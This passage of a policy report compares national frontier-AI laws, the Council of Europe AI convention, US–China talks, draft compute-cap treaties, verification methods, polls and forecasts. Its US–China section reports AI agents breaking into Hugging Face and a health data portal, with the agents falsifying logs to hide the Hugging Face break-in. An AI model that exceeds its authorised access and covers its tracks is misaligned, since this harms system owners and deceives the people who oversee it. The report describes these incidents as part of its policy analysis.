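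South Korea also left the details to later rules, so doing that cannot explain the different outcomes. It probably helped in Korea, as it did in the EU, because parties could vote for a general duty before agreeing on whom it would bind. But the Assembly gave up control over the details, and the ministry then set criteria that no model met, which a Canadian minister could also have done.

Combining subjects in one bill helped in South Korea but hurt in Canada. South Korea merged several AI bills and added industrial support, which gave members who cared little for regulation a reason to vote yes. Canada attached AI to a privacy reform that had opponents of its own. The practice may prove most useful in Britain, where the government could amend a cyber bill that is near the end of its passage without needing a new slot in the timetable. However, any amendment must fit the subject of cybersecurity,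 which makes a general training standard unlikely.

Canada's AIDA ran out of parliamentary time, as the first Korean bill had in 2024. A shortage of time does not explain why the United Kingdom passed no law, because its government had a large majority and up to five years to legislate.

Government priority fits the British case better. A cabinet with such a majority can normally pass the bills it cares about, and this one had not published a draft in more than two years. Burnham admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to give AI a minister in the Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* notes that the cyber bill changed hands and that the department that first proposed it no longer exists. But priority is hard to measure separately from the result, and the explanation is circular if the only evidence that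 a government did not care about a bill is that it never introduced one.

The United States probably influenced Britain most. In February 2025 the press reported, citing unnamed Labour figures, that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the new Trump administration. Britain also depends on American companies for access to the models its institute tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing such models. The institute regained access only after ministers had talked to the companies and to Washington. A statute would make this access a legal right, but the government has only just regained it and may not want to risk a reaction from Washington.

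American pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain missed its first deadline, the end of 2024, before Trump took office. Canada's bill stalled over domestic disputes and died two weeks before his inauguration. South Korea passed its law 25 days before the inauguration. The Korean ministry wrote the decree afterwards, during trade talks in which the government promised not to discriminate against American companies in its digital rules. The decree's threshold covers no American companies, which is consistent with that promise, but the ministry also had its own reason to be lenient because it wanted Korean AI companies to grow.

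Three cases can prove very little about five explanations. Suppose that each explanation were a coin toss, present or absent in each country with no connection to the outcome. The chance that one of them would match the pattern of one success and two failures exactly, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)^3, or one in four. The chance that at least one of the five would do so is

1 − (3/4)^5 ≈ 0.76

A neat explanation would therefore appear by chance about three times in four, even if no one adjusted the definition of "priority" or "pressure" to fit. The countries also influenced one another, and they differ in many other ways, such as how much their economies stand to gain from building AI models.

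Comparing two attempts in one country is somewhat more informative. South Korea's bills of 2023 and 2024 went through the same Assembly procedure, and committees merged rival texts both times. The second attempt came when the new members had more than three years of their term left, after ChatGPT had made AI a public concern and the EU had adopted its AI law. In Britain, the same majority that was never given a frontier AI bill to vote on was close to passing the cyber bill. This suggests that the obstacle was the government's unwillingness to regulate AI developers, not the difficulty of getting a technical bill through Parliament.

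South Korea is less far ahead of Canada and the United Kingdom than passing a law suggests. The law's grace period runs until at least 22 January 2027, so in early December 2026 no regulator in any of the three countries could fine a company for how it trained a frontier model.

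## Treaties and government agreements on AI

In Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature a treaty on how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, usually called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. Canada and the United Kingdom have signed the treaty but have no statute on frontier AI, while South Korea has such a statute but has not signed the treaty. In early December 2026 the treaty was still not in force, and it would hardly affect the training of frontier models if it were.

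### What the convention requires of governments

The Council's member states drafted the convention over two years with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). China did not take part.

All the duties fall on governments. Each must "adopt or maintain" measures to make sure that AI respects human rights and does not undermine democratic institutions or the courts. A government whose laws already do this can comply without passing new ones.

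Article 16 comes closest to a training standard. It requires governments to have measures, applied throughout an AI system's life, to identify, assess and reduce its risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. "Where appropriate", these measures must require testing before the system's first use. Article 12 asks governments to promote reliability, which "could include" rules on security. A government could cite Article 12 to defend a law on protecting model weights, but the article does not require one.

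The convention covers AI systems that have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not mention training compute, general-purpose models or catastrophic accidents. A small program that decides who gets welfare payments could therefore matter more under the convention than the largest chatbot.

Parties to the convention must report on their progress within two years of joining and periodically after that. A conference of the parties can make recommendations, and governments settle disputes by negotiation. Each country must also have an independent body to oversee compliance, but no international body can penalise a government. The convention would be legally binding, but it is soft law in two of the three senses scholars use, because its duties are imprecise and no court interprets them.

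### Companies and unfinished models

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government must "address" the risks by either applying the convention's principles or taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice by the time it ratifies. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, and Ukraine has chosen to take other measures. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova attributes the different treatment of public and private bodies to the setting in which governments negotiated the text.

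The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, so a company that already complies with the Act should get no new duties from the convention. For Europe's AI companies, the convention therefore has no depth in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, which is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

Article 3 also leaves out national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use". Most training happens before a system is available, so this last exclusion exempts most of what a training standard would regulate.

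There are two exceptions. The first is that the convention still applies when a developer tests an unfinished system in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The break-ins by unreleased models in 2026 might qualify, particularly if personal data was at risk. Australia says an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The second exception is that governments must still exchange information, as appropriate, about risks that have arisen in research.

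### The wait for five ratifications

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. Once it has them, a three-month period begins, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the month after that period ends.

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories by late October 2026, and only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The European Parliament had consented to ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua reported. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May, twenty months after the EU signed. As far as is publicly known, nobody else had ratified by early December.

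The convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member state. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed for itself, because the EU acts for them. Fifteen other member states have signed, including the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Andorra and San Marino.

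Two earlier Council of Europe conventions show how long a treaty can take to enter into force. The cybercrime convention had the same rule of five ratifications, including three by member states, and the data protection convention needed ratification by five member states.

| Convention | Opened | In force | Time taken | Ratifications after 27 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | January 1981 | October 1985 | 56 months | 2 |
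| Cybercrime | November 2001 | July 2004 | 31 months | 4 |
| AI | September 2024 | April 2027 at the earliest | 31 months or more | 1 |

The AI convention could match the pace of the cybercrime convention only if four more governments ratified before the end of December 2026. One reason for the slow start is that the EU's single ratification replaces 27 national ones, so small EU countries that might have ratified quickly cannot help reach five ratifications. The first five countries to ratify the cybercrime convention were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania, and all but Albania are now in the EU.

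The remaining signatories do not seem to be in a hurry to ratify. North Macedonia signed in May 2026, and its government then planned to do a legal analysis and review national law before ratifying, according to the Macedonian news site Meta.mk. In Mazzega's collection of environmental treaties, half of the states that ratified did so more than 2.66 years after signing. The first signatories of the AI convention will reach that point in May 2027.

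A convention that starts slowly can still succeed. The cybercrime convention now has more than 70 parties, including the United States, which ratified it in 2006 and needed no new statute because its criminal law already met the requirements. The AI convention would require little more of the United States, because its federal clause lets federal countries accept the duties for their national governments and only recommend them to their states.

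Governments would find it hard to turn the Council of Europe's AI convention into a frontier AI treaty later, because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect. By contrast, two thirds of the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits. The convention's preamble allows for further instruments, so some parties could agree a separate protocol on frontier models. But China, where many of the other leading developers are based, could join the convention only after it enters into force, and only if every existing party consented.

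### The summit declarations

Governments agree much faster on non-binding texts. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The signatories agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers promised to work on common thresholds for severe risks, but China did not sign their statement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a text on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 New Delhi summit, which is mainly about sharing the benefits of AI.

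In 2024, Belfield hoped that governments would use these summits to develop safeguards that an international agency could later monitor, but none of the declarations contains any. The number of signatories grew as the summits focused less on the dangers of frontier models, which fits Poirier and Hoffman's suspicion that large groups produce weaker texts.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

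A binding limit on training would need the United States and China above all, because most frontier developers are there. At the two countries' first formal talks on the dangers of AI, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US controls on chip exports, according to people who attended. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) adds that the two governments nevertheless agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

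Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks. He told the newspaper that the administration did not seem particularly interested until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reported. Later that week President Trump received President Xi Jinping, and the White House announced a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on communication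 in military crises, according to ABC News (2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

The Greek technology site InfoCom points out that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

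In November 2026 the two governments also reached an understanding on human control of military AI, but it appears in no written statement, so neither will have a text to cite if they later disagree about what they accepted. The 2024 promise about nuclear weapons did at least appear in each government's own published account of the Peru meeting.

The incident channel places no duty on companies, so it depends on what each government can find out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country is a likely trigger. In one of the 2026 incidents, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face,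 a site where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

The United States has only state reporting rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that would create federal ones, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. Without federal rules, the Treasury could learn of an incident from the news, as the public sometimes has. A president can set up a hotline without Congress, but probably needs a statute to ensure that the government learns of the incidents it would report on it.

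Other specialists interviewed by VOA would set the threshold higher. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would exclude most known break-ins, even though these early warnings might prevent a worse accident.

### A cap on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty much stricter than anything governments have discussed. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers believe that an AI much more capable than people in every field would probably cause human extinction. They want a halt that could last for decades.

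The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need advance approval, and smaller ones need none. Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10^23 operations. The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American states' threshold, and crossing either of those only triggers paperwork. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, used about four times as much compute as the cap allows. The 10,000-chip run in the first section would pass the threshold for approval in its first 42 minutes and the cap before the end of its third day.

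For a run that needs approval, a developer would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities.

To make cheating slow, the draft allows nobody to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000. With the first section's assumption that a run achieves 40% of peak speed, they perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second, so reaching the cap in secret would take

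10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

or about five years. But the methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two thirds each year. After five years of this, a developer could match a model trained at today's cap with

10^24 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^21 operations

The same 16 chips could do that in about a week, and the run would be too small to need approval. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that makes training more efficient. This is the most controversial part of the draft, and they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Without the ban, the cap would restrict training less every year unless governments kept lowering it.

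The draft would let governments change the thresholds without ratifying a new treaty. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change them at once for 30 days. A longer change would need the approval of an executive council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

### Licensing at home and chips from abroad

Belfield first proposes national rules for frontier training runs, which could range from notice and risk assessment to advance approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear plants, would check whether each country's rules met a common standard. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced AI chips.

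Companies and governments need AI chips, so cutting off the supply would be a powerful penalty. It would also be easier to carry out than most penalties, because few firms make the chips. Belfield notes that each sensitive item on the main list of nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production have between one and three. Exporters would first record each chip in a registry with an identity number, then add random audits of chip locations, and later build controls into the hardware.

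The threat is weakest against China, which makes its own AI chips and has been under American export controls since 2022. Belfield also says that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms let developers use less compute. Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 operations suggests that this is happening. A licensing system could lower its threshold in response, but it would then have to supervise more developers, and Belfield's plan is attractive partly because it covers only five to ten very large companies.

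### How the parties could check

Both plans depend on inspectors being able to find the chips and tell what they are being used for. In their earlier study of verification, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. A government could cheat by spreading one training run across several modest sites, none of which would look unusual in satellite images.

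Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras immediately if a government let them in. Checking remotely is harder. Servers around the world could be used to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to their signals, but a cheat who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the response. To show what its chips are doing, a country could rerun part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, but no such data centre exists yet.

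Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. For example, 128 chips could communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection would carry text generated by a finished model, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train with other groups of chips. Inspectors could use this method without reading a company's code, though they would need access to the building.

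If inspectors suspect a hidden site, the draft treaty allows a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any country. But the executive council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. To find sites that inspectors can't visit, Scher and colleagues rely on American and Chinese intelligence agencies and on insiders, who would get legal protection and a right to asylum abroad. Blocking an inspection would itself look suspicious, but it would be weaker evidence than inspectors could gather on site.

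### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, warns that companies could be close to automating AI research and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Its only request is that the US government support work with other countries to develop the technical methods and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI development.

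They published it on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Both companies responded favourably. OpenAI wrote that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and Anthropic wrote that its own research pointed to the need for such tools, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

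The request includes no threshold, date, limit or call for a pause. Signatories disagree about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

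Many people could sign the statement because it commits them to very little. It would still be useful if governments acted on it. Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart describe need years of work, and a government that wants a treaty in an emergency will not have that much time. The US government could pay for much of that research from existing budgets, without new powers over companies.

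### How a state could leave

Governments are more likely to join an agreement they can leave, but an easy exit makes the other members' restraint less secure. The Council of Europe's AI convention allows any party to leave on three months' notice without giving a reason. This does no great harm because little depends on its members staying, but an exit clause would matter far more in an agreement that capped training.

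Finke proposes a cap that ends after five years. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions under which development could safely resume, covering rogue AI, misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it expire. A party could also withdraw early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

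Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28% had notice periods of four months or less. The 1991 START treaty required six months' notice, and its successor, New START, required three.

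The same four months would give members less protection from one another. Under a cap like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, the data centres already exist, so a country that withdraws can start a large run on the day its notice expires. A longer notice period would give the others more time to persuade it to stay or to prepare, but would leave every member exposed for longer to a country outside the agreement. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

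Governments also dispute whether a withdrawal is valid. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing hostile American policy, and the United States and others still treat it as bound by the treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause allowing withdrawal over extraordinary events, citing the threat of missile attacks from terrorists and rogue states.

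The two designs also have opposite defaults. Finke's limits expire after five years unless they are extended, and a government that wants to resume large training runs can refuse an extension. Scher and colleagues would keep the limits until certain conditions were met, including a record of researchers solving safety problems over several years and government controls against misuse. The United States and China could each veto any change, so either could keep the cap in place permanently. In Tsebelis's terms, a veto protects the existing rule, so a government's willingness to sign may depend on whether the cap would still apply by default in year six.

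### Which would need new national laws

| | Council of Europe convention | US–China incident channel | Scher and colleagues' draft | Belfield's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | The two governments | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
| Duty on training | Almost none, since it excludes most research and development | None | No runs above 10^24 operations; approval from 10^22 | Notice and risk assessment; later perhaps approval |
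| Trigger | Potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | A serious incident, not yet defined | Training compute | Training compute, about 10^26 operations in 2024 |
| Who could block it | Each government, for itself | Either government | The United States or China | National legislatures; countries that export chips |
| Further law needed | National measures, unless existing law is enough | Incident reporting rules for companies | Bans on training and research; chip tracking | Licensing statutes; access for inspectors |
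| Who enforces it | National oversight bodies | Nobody | Inspectors, then sanctions or stronger action | National regulators, by denying chips |

Scher and colleagues' draft would need the most legislation. Each government would have to ban private companies from exceeding the cap. In the United States, that would take an act of Congress even after the Senate had consented to the treaty. A ban on research would also invite a First Amendment challenge on free speech grounds.

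Parts of Belfield's plan could start under existing law. The US government already controls chip exports, and in June 2026 it used its export control powers to force two Anthropic models off the market. Congress would have to pass new legislation to license training runs inside the United States or to allow inspections by an international agency. A similar process for nuclear inspections took 11 years. The United States signed an agreement in 1998 to give the International Atomic Energy Agency wider access to its civilian sites, the Senate consented in 2004, Congress passed the implementing act in 2006, and the agreement took effect in 2009.

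China would face fewer formal obstacles. The Standing Committee of its legislature can ratify a treaty and pass the laws to implement it, and it does not ordinarily resist the Communist Party's leaders. Chinese negotiators would therefore have more reason to fear that the American side could not keep its promises, which would depend on Congress.

### The objections in Washington and Beijing

American policymakers mostly object that limits would sacrifice the US lead in AI. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI policy centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among them for formal talks with China on governing AI. The incidents of the following months led the government to join talks, but President Trump still insists that the United States should not share its technological lead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks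 of their own draft.

Sullivan said that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit an AI capability as a trap. The 2024 talks turned to export controls because Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back. Belfield's plan would make those controls a permanent system for deciding who may buy chips, which is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials.

Both the American and Chinese governments could have reason to object to a cap on training. People could keep using models trained before it took effect, so American companies would keep their better models. But those companies could no longer use their larger supply of chips to train much stronger ones, and Chinese companies could catch up by using better methods unless the ban on research into such methods worked. Each government would have to judge which effect was greater, and each has a reason to assume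 the one that is worse for itself.

Scher and colleagues would therefore start with transparency and steps to build confidence, and add limits as political support grew. The incident channel could be a first step. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. He also thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

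## What counts, polls and forecasts add

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so any rules they make have to cover models built abroad. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what twenty such jurisdictions had written about general-purpose AI by 30 July 2026 and how much of it was law.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

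The sample is the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Peru. Each qualified only if, by outside estimates, no company based there had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. France qualifies because those estimates don't put any of Mistral's models above that threshold.

Five researchers searched statutes, decrees, official guidance, strategies and bills, and kept the 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with risks specific to such models, such as loss of control. They extracted every section on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating or verifying models, prohibiting uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. Each section normally became one record, marked with its legal force and the party that bears the duty. If a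 full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded this as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law. For evaluation, the share is about 4% (6 of 136 provisions). Ninety of the 136 let the evaluated party assess itself. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, and only the EU's can act on what it finds. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would create binding evaluation duties, but none has passed.

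Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. But they also list Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, along with the EU's Article 55, as applying to companies that build models, so their conclusion is slightly too strong as a description of the legal texts. In practice, the conclusion was right when the Korean law took effect, because the government thought the law covered no existing model.

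The 22% is a share of sections of text, so it would fall if Singapore published another long testing guide, even if nobody's duties changed. The researchers chose the jurisdictions for variety, not at random. They built the four subjects partly from the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete, and left out company pledges and military uses. Non-binding text may carry more weight in some countries than in others. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

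Even so, the mapping and the histories of individual laws both show that governments have found it easier to write about frontier risks than to impose duties on the companies that create them. The mapping also shows that the EU is an outlier, which a reader who knew only the AI Act and the American state laws could miss.

### How many bills become law

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by a count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The share is

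131 ÷ 1,134 ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. The count comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which wants Congress to override state AI laws and so has a reason to show that there are many of them.

Federal bills do much worse. In recent Congresses, only about 2% of the bills introduced have become law under their own number. That figure understates what Congress enacts, because negotiators fold the text of many bills into larger ones. It is also low because sponsors introduce many bills they never expect to pass. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of AI bills, listed one as enacted by 16 June 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. That act bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

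Neither percentage is a good estimate of a frontier bill's chances, because most AI bills have nothing to do with how companies train frontier models. A state bill on political deepfakes, for example, faces different opponents and usually has no White House memo against it. Two state laws signed in 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, put duties on frontier developers. If the industry count includes both, they make up 1.5% of the 131.

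Looking only at frontier bills creates the opposite problem. Three of the six state texts compared in the section on state laws were enacted, a far higher rate than 12%, but those texts drew attention because they got far. A bill that dies in committee in a small state leaves little trace. CSIS compared several state bills through June 2026 and found that modest bills close to industry practice became law while the most demanding ones stalled. This finding matches the histories of SB 1047 and SB 53, but the comparison covers much the same bills, so it adds little independent evidence.

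### What Americans tell pollsters

Large majorities of Americans favour binding rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that finished ten days earlier, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the reverse, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

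The size of the majority for federal oversight depends on the question. In June, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight different ways. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that support ranged from 59% to 78%. It was lowest for national security testing of the most capable models, the option closest to what the government was then setting up. In the same survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch, but agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate support because some people agree with almost any statement.

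Support for a pause varies even more. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters backed the bill to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence when the pollster Data for Progress asked only whether they supported or opposed it. Quinnipiac offered four options. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. Another 14% wanted to keep the present pace and 5% wanted to speed up, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report on the poll. Depending on the poll, a legislator can find majority support for a pause or a majority that prefers something milder.

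Most of these questions also leave out the arguments that voters would hear in a real campaign. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey in which 1,202 adults read briefings and arguments for and against each proposal, which experts from both sides had checked. Majorities found the opposing arguments convincing, for example that caution would hurt innovation. Even so, 79% favoured a government test before companies put certain AI programs into use, and 74% favoured making companies tell the government, on request, how they had trained them. These programs make decisions about matters such as hiring and health care, so the result bears only indirectly on frontier models.

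### Support for international limits

Americans are more divided about working with other countries. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters from May 2026, in which 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. But in the University of Maryland survey, which gave respondents arguments on both sides, 74% supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, and Republicans were as favourable as Democrats. People may like a specific treaty more than coordination in general, though that treaty concerns weapons and the survey was nine months older than the Fox News poll.

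An experiment separates these preferences more carefully. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that differed on three features: whether the rules put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because the features varied at random, the difference in how often people chose proposals with and without a feature measures that feature's effect.

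Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Government control and international rules each added only about three points. Five of the seven publics preferred international rules. The other two were in the countries whose agreement a cap on training would need most. The Chinese preferred national rules, and the Americans had no clear preference.

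The experiment is limited as evidence about training because its proposals dealt with AI at work, in policing and in war. It also varied whether rules were international but not which countries took part, so it cannot show whether Americans would accept a training cap more readily if China accepted the same one. Research on climate suggests they might. In a 2013 study, the political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve varied the terms of imaginary climate agreements in the United States and three European countries. Support rose with the number of countries taking part and fell as the cost to households increased.

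### From majorities to statutes

Public support often fails to become law. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 with what the US government did over the next four years. When 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened about 43% of the time. They also found that affluent citizens and organised interests had much more influence than average citizens. Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most issues, which makes their influence hard to separate. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found in 2012 that state policy on 39 subjects matched majority opinion only about half the time.

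If the 43% were spread evenly over the four years, the chance in any one year would be

1 − 0.57^(1/4) ≈ 0.13

So even a proposal with overwhelming support should be expected to fail in most years.

A more specific reason for pessimism about AI is that a frontier law would still need some Republican senators next year. Republican voters do not seem to be the obstacle, since 63% of them backed even the Sanders–Casar pause in the Data for Progress poll. But Senator Kennedy says his fellow Republicans in the Senate do not want regulation. One explanation for this gap between voters and senators is that senators do not expect to lose votes over the issue.

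That may be changing. Crowell & Moring cites a November 2026 exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the poll combined the two subjects, a senator could read the result as a warning about electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures, but these restricted data centre construction and did not require safety tests.

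### What forecasters expected

Forecasters have tried to estimate the probability of a federal law or a treaty. Metaculus combines the predictions of its users. Polymarket and Kalshi sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 28 cents implies a chance of roughly 28%. Manifold works the same way with play money.

The question closest to a training standard is Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covers 2026. Its rules appear in a Manifold market of the same name that copies its outcome. The answer is yes if a federal law or executive order imposes at least one new safety requirement on a private developer or deployer. The requirement must aim to prevent material harm and apply because of a model's general capability, not because of a particular use, audience or type of content. Risk assessments and incident reports would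 count, so a federal copy of California's SB 53 would be enough. President Trump's voluntary framework of June 2026 would not count.

Real-money markets have used different rules. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* counts a law only if it forbids creating or releasing specific systems, limits how companies train them, restricts their uses, or requires human oversight. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a page for trading a Kalshi contract, leaves out human oversight and adds certain export restrictions. A federal copy of SB 53 would probably not count in either market, but a ban on chatbots that talk to minors probably would. Despite the markets' names, their prices are therefore weak evidence about training standards. A narrower option in Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* covers limits on models above a certain size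 or amount of compute.

The Metaculus question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". Manifold's question *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* covers only a formal halt to training or deploying systems beyond some threshold, with serious enforcement.

| Event | Deadline | Probability | Date of forecast | Forecaster |
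|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on models by size or compute | 3 January 2027 | 13% | October 2025 | Manifold |
| Law restricting AI creation, training, uses or exports | End of 2026 | 32% | March 2026 | Solflare (Kalshi contract) |
| Law restricting AI creation, training or uses, or requiring human oversight | End of 2026 | 28% | May 2026 | Polymarket |
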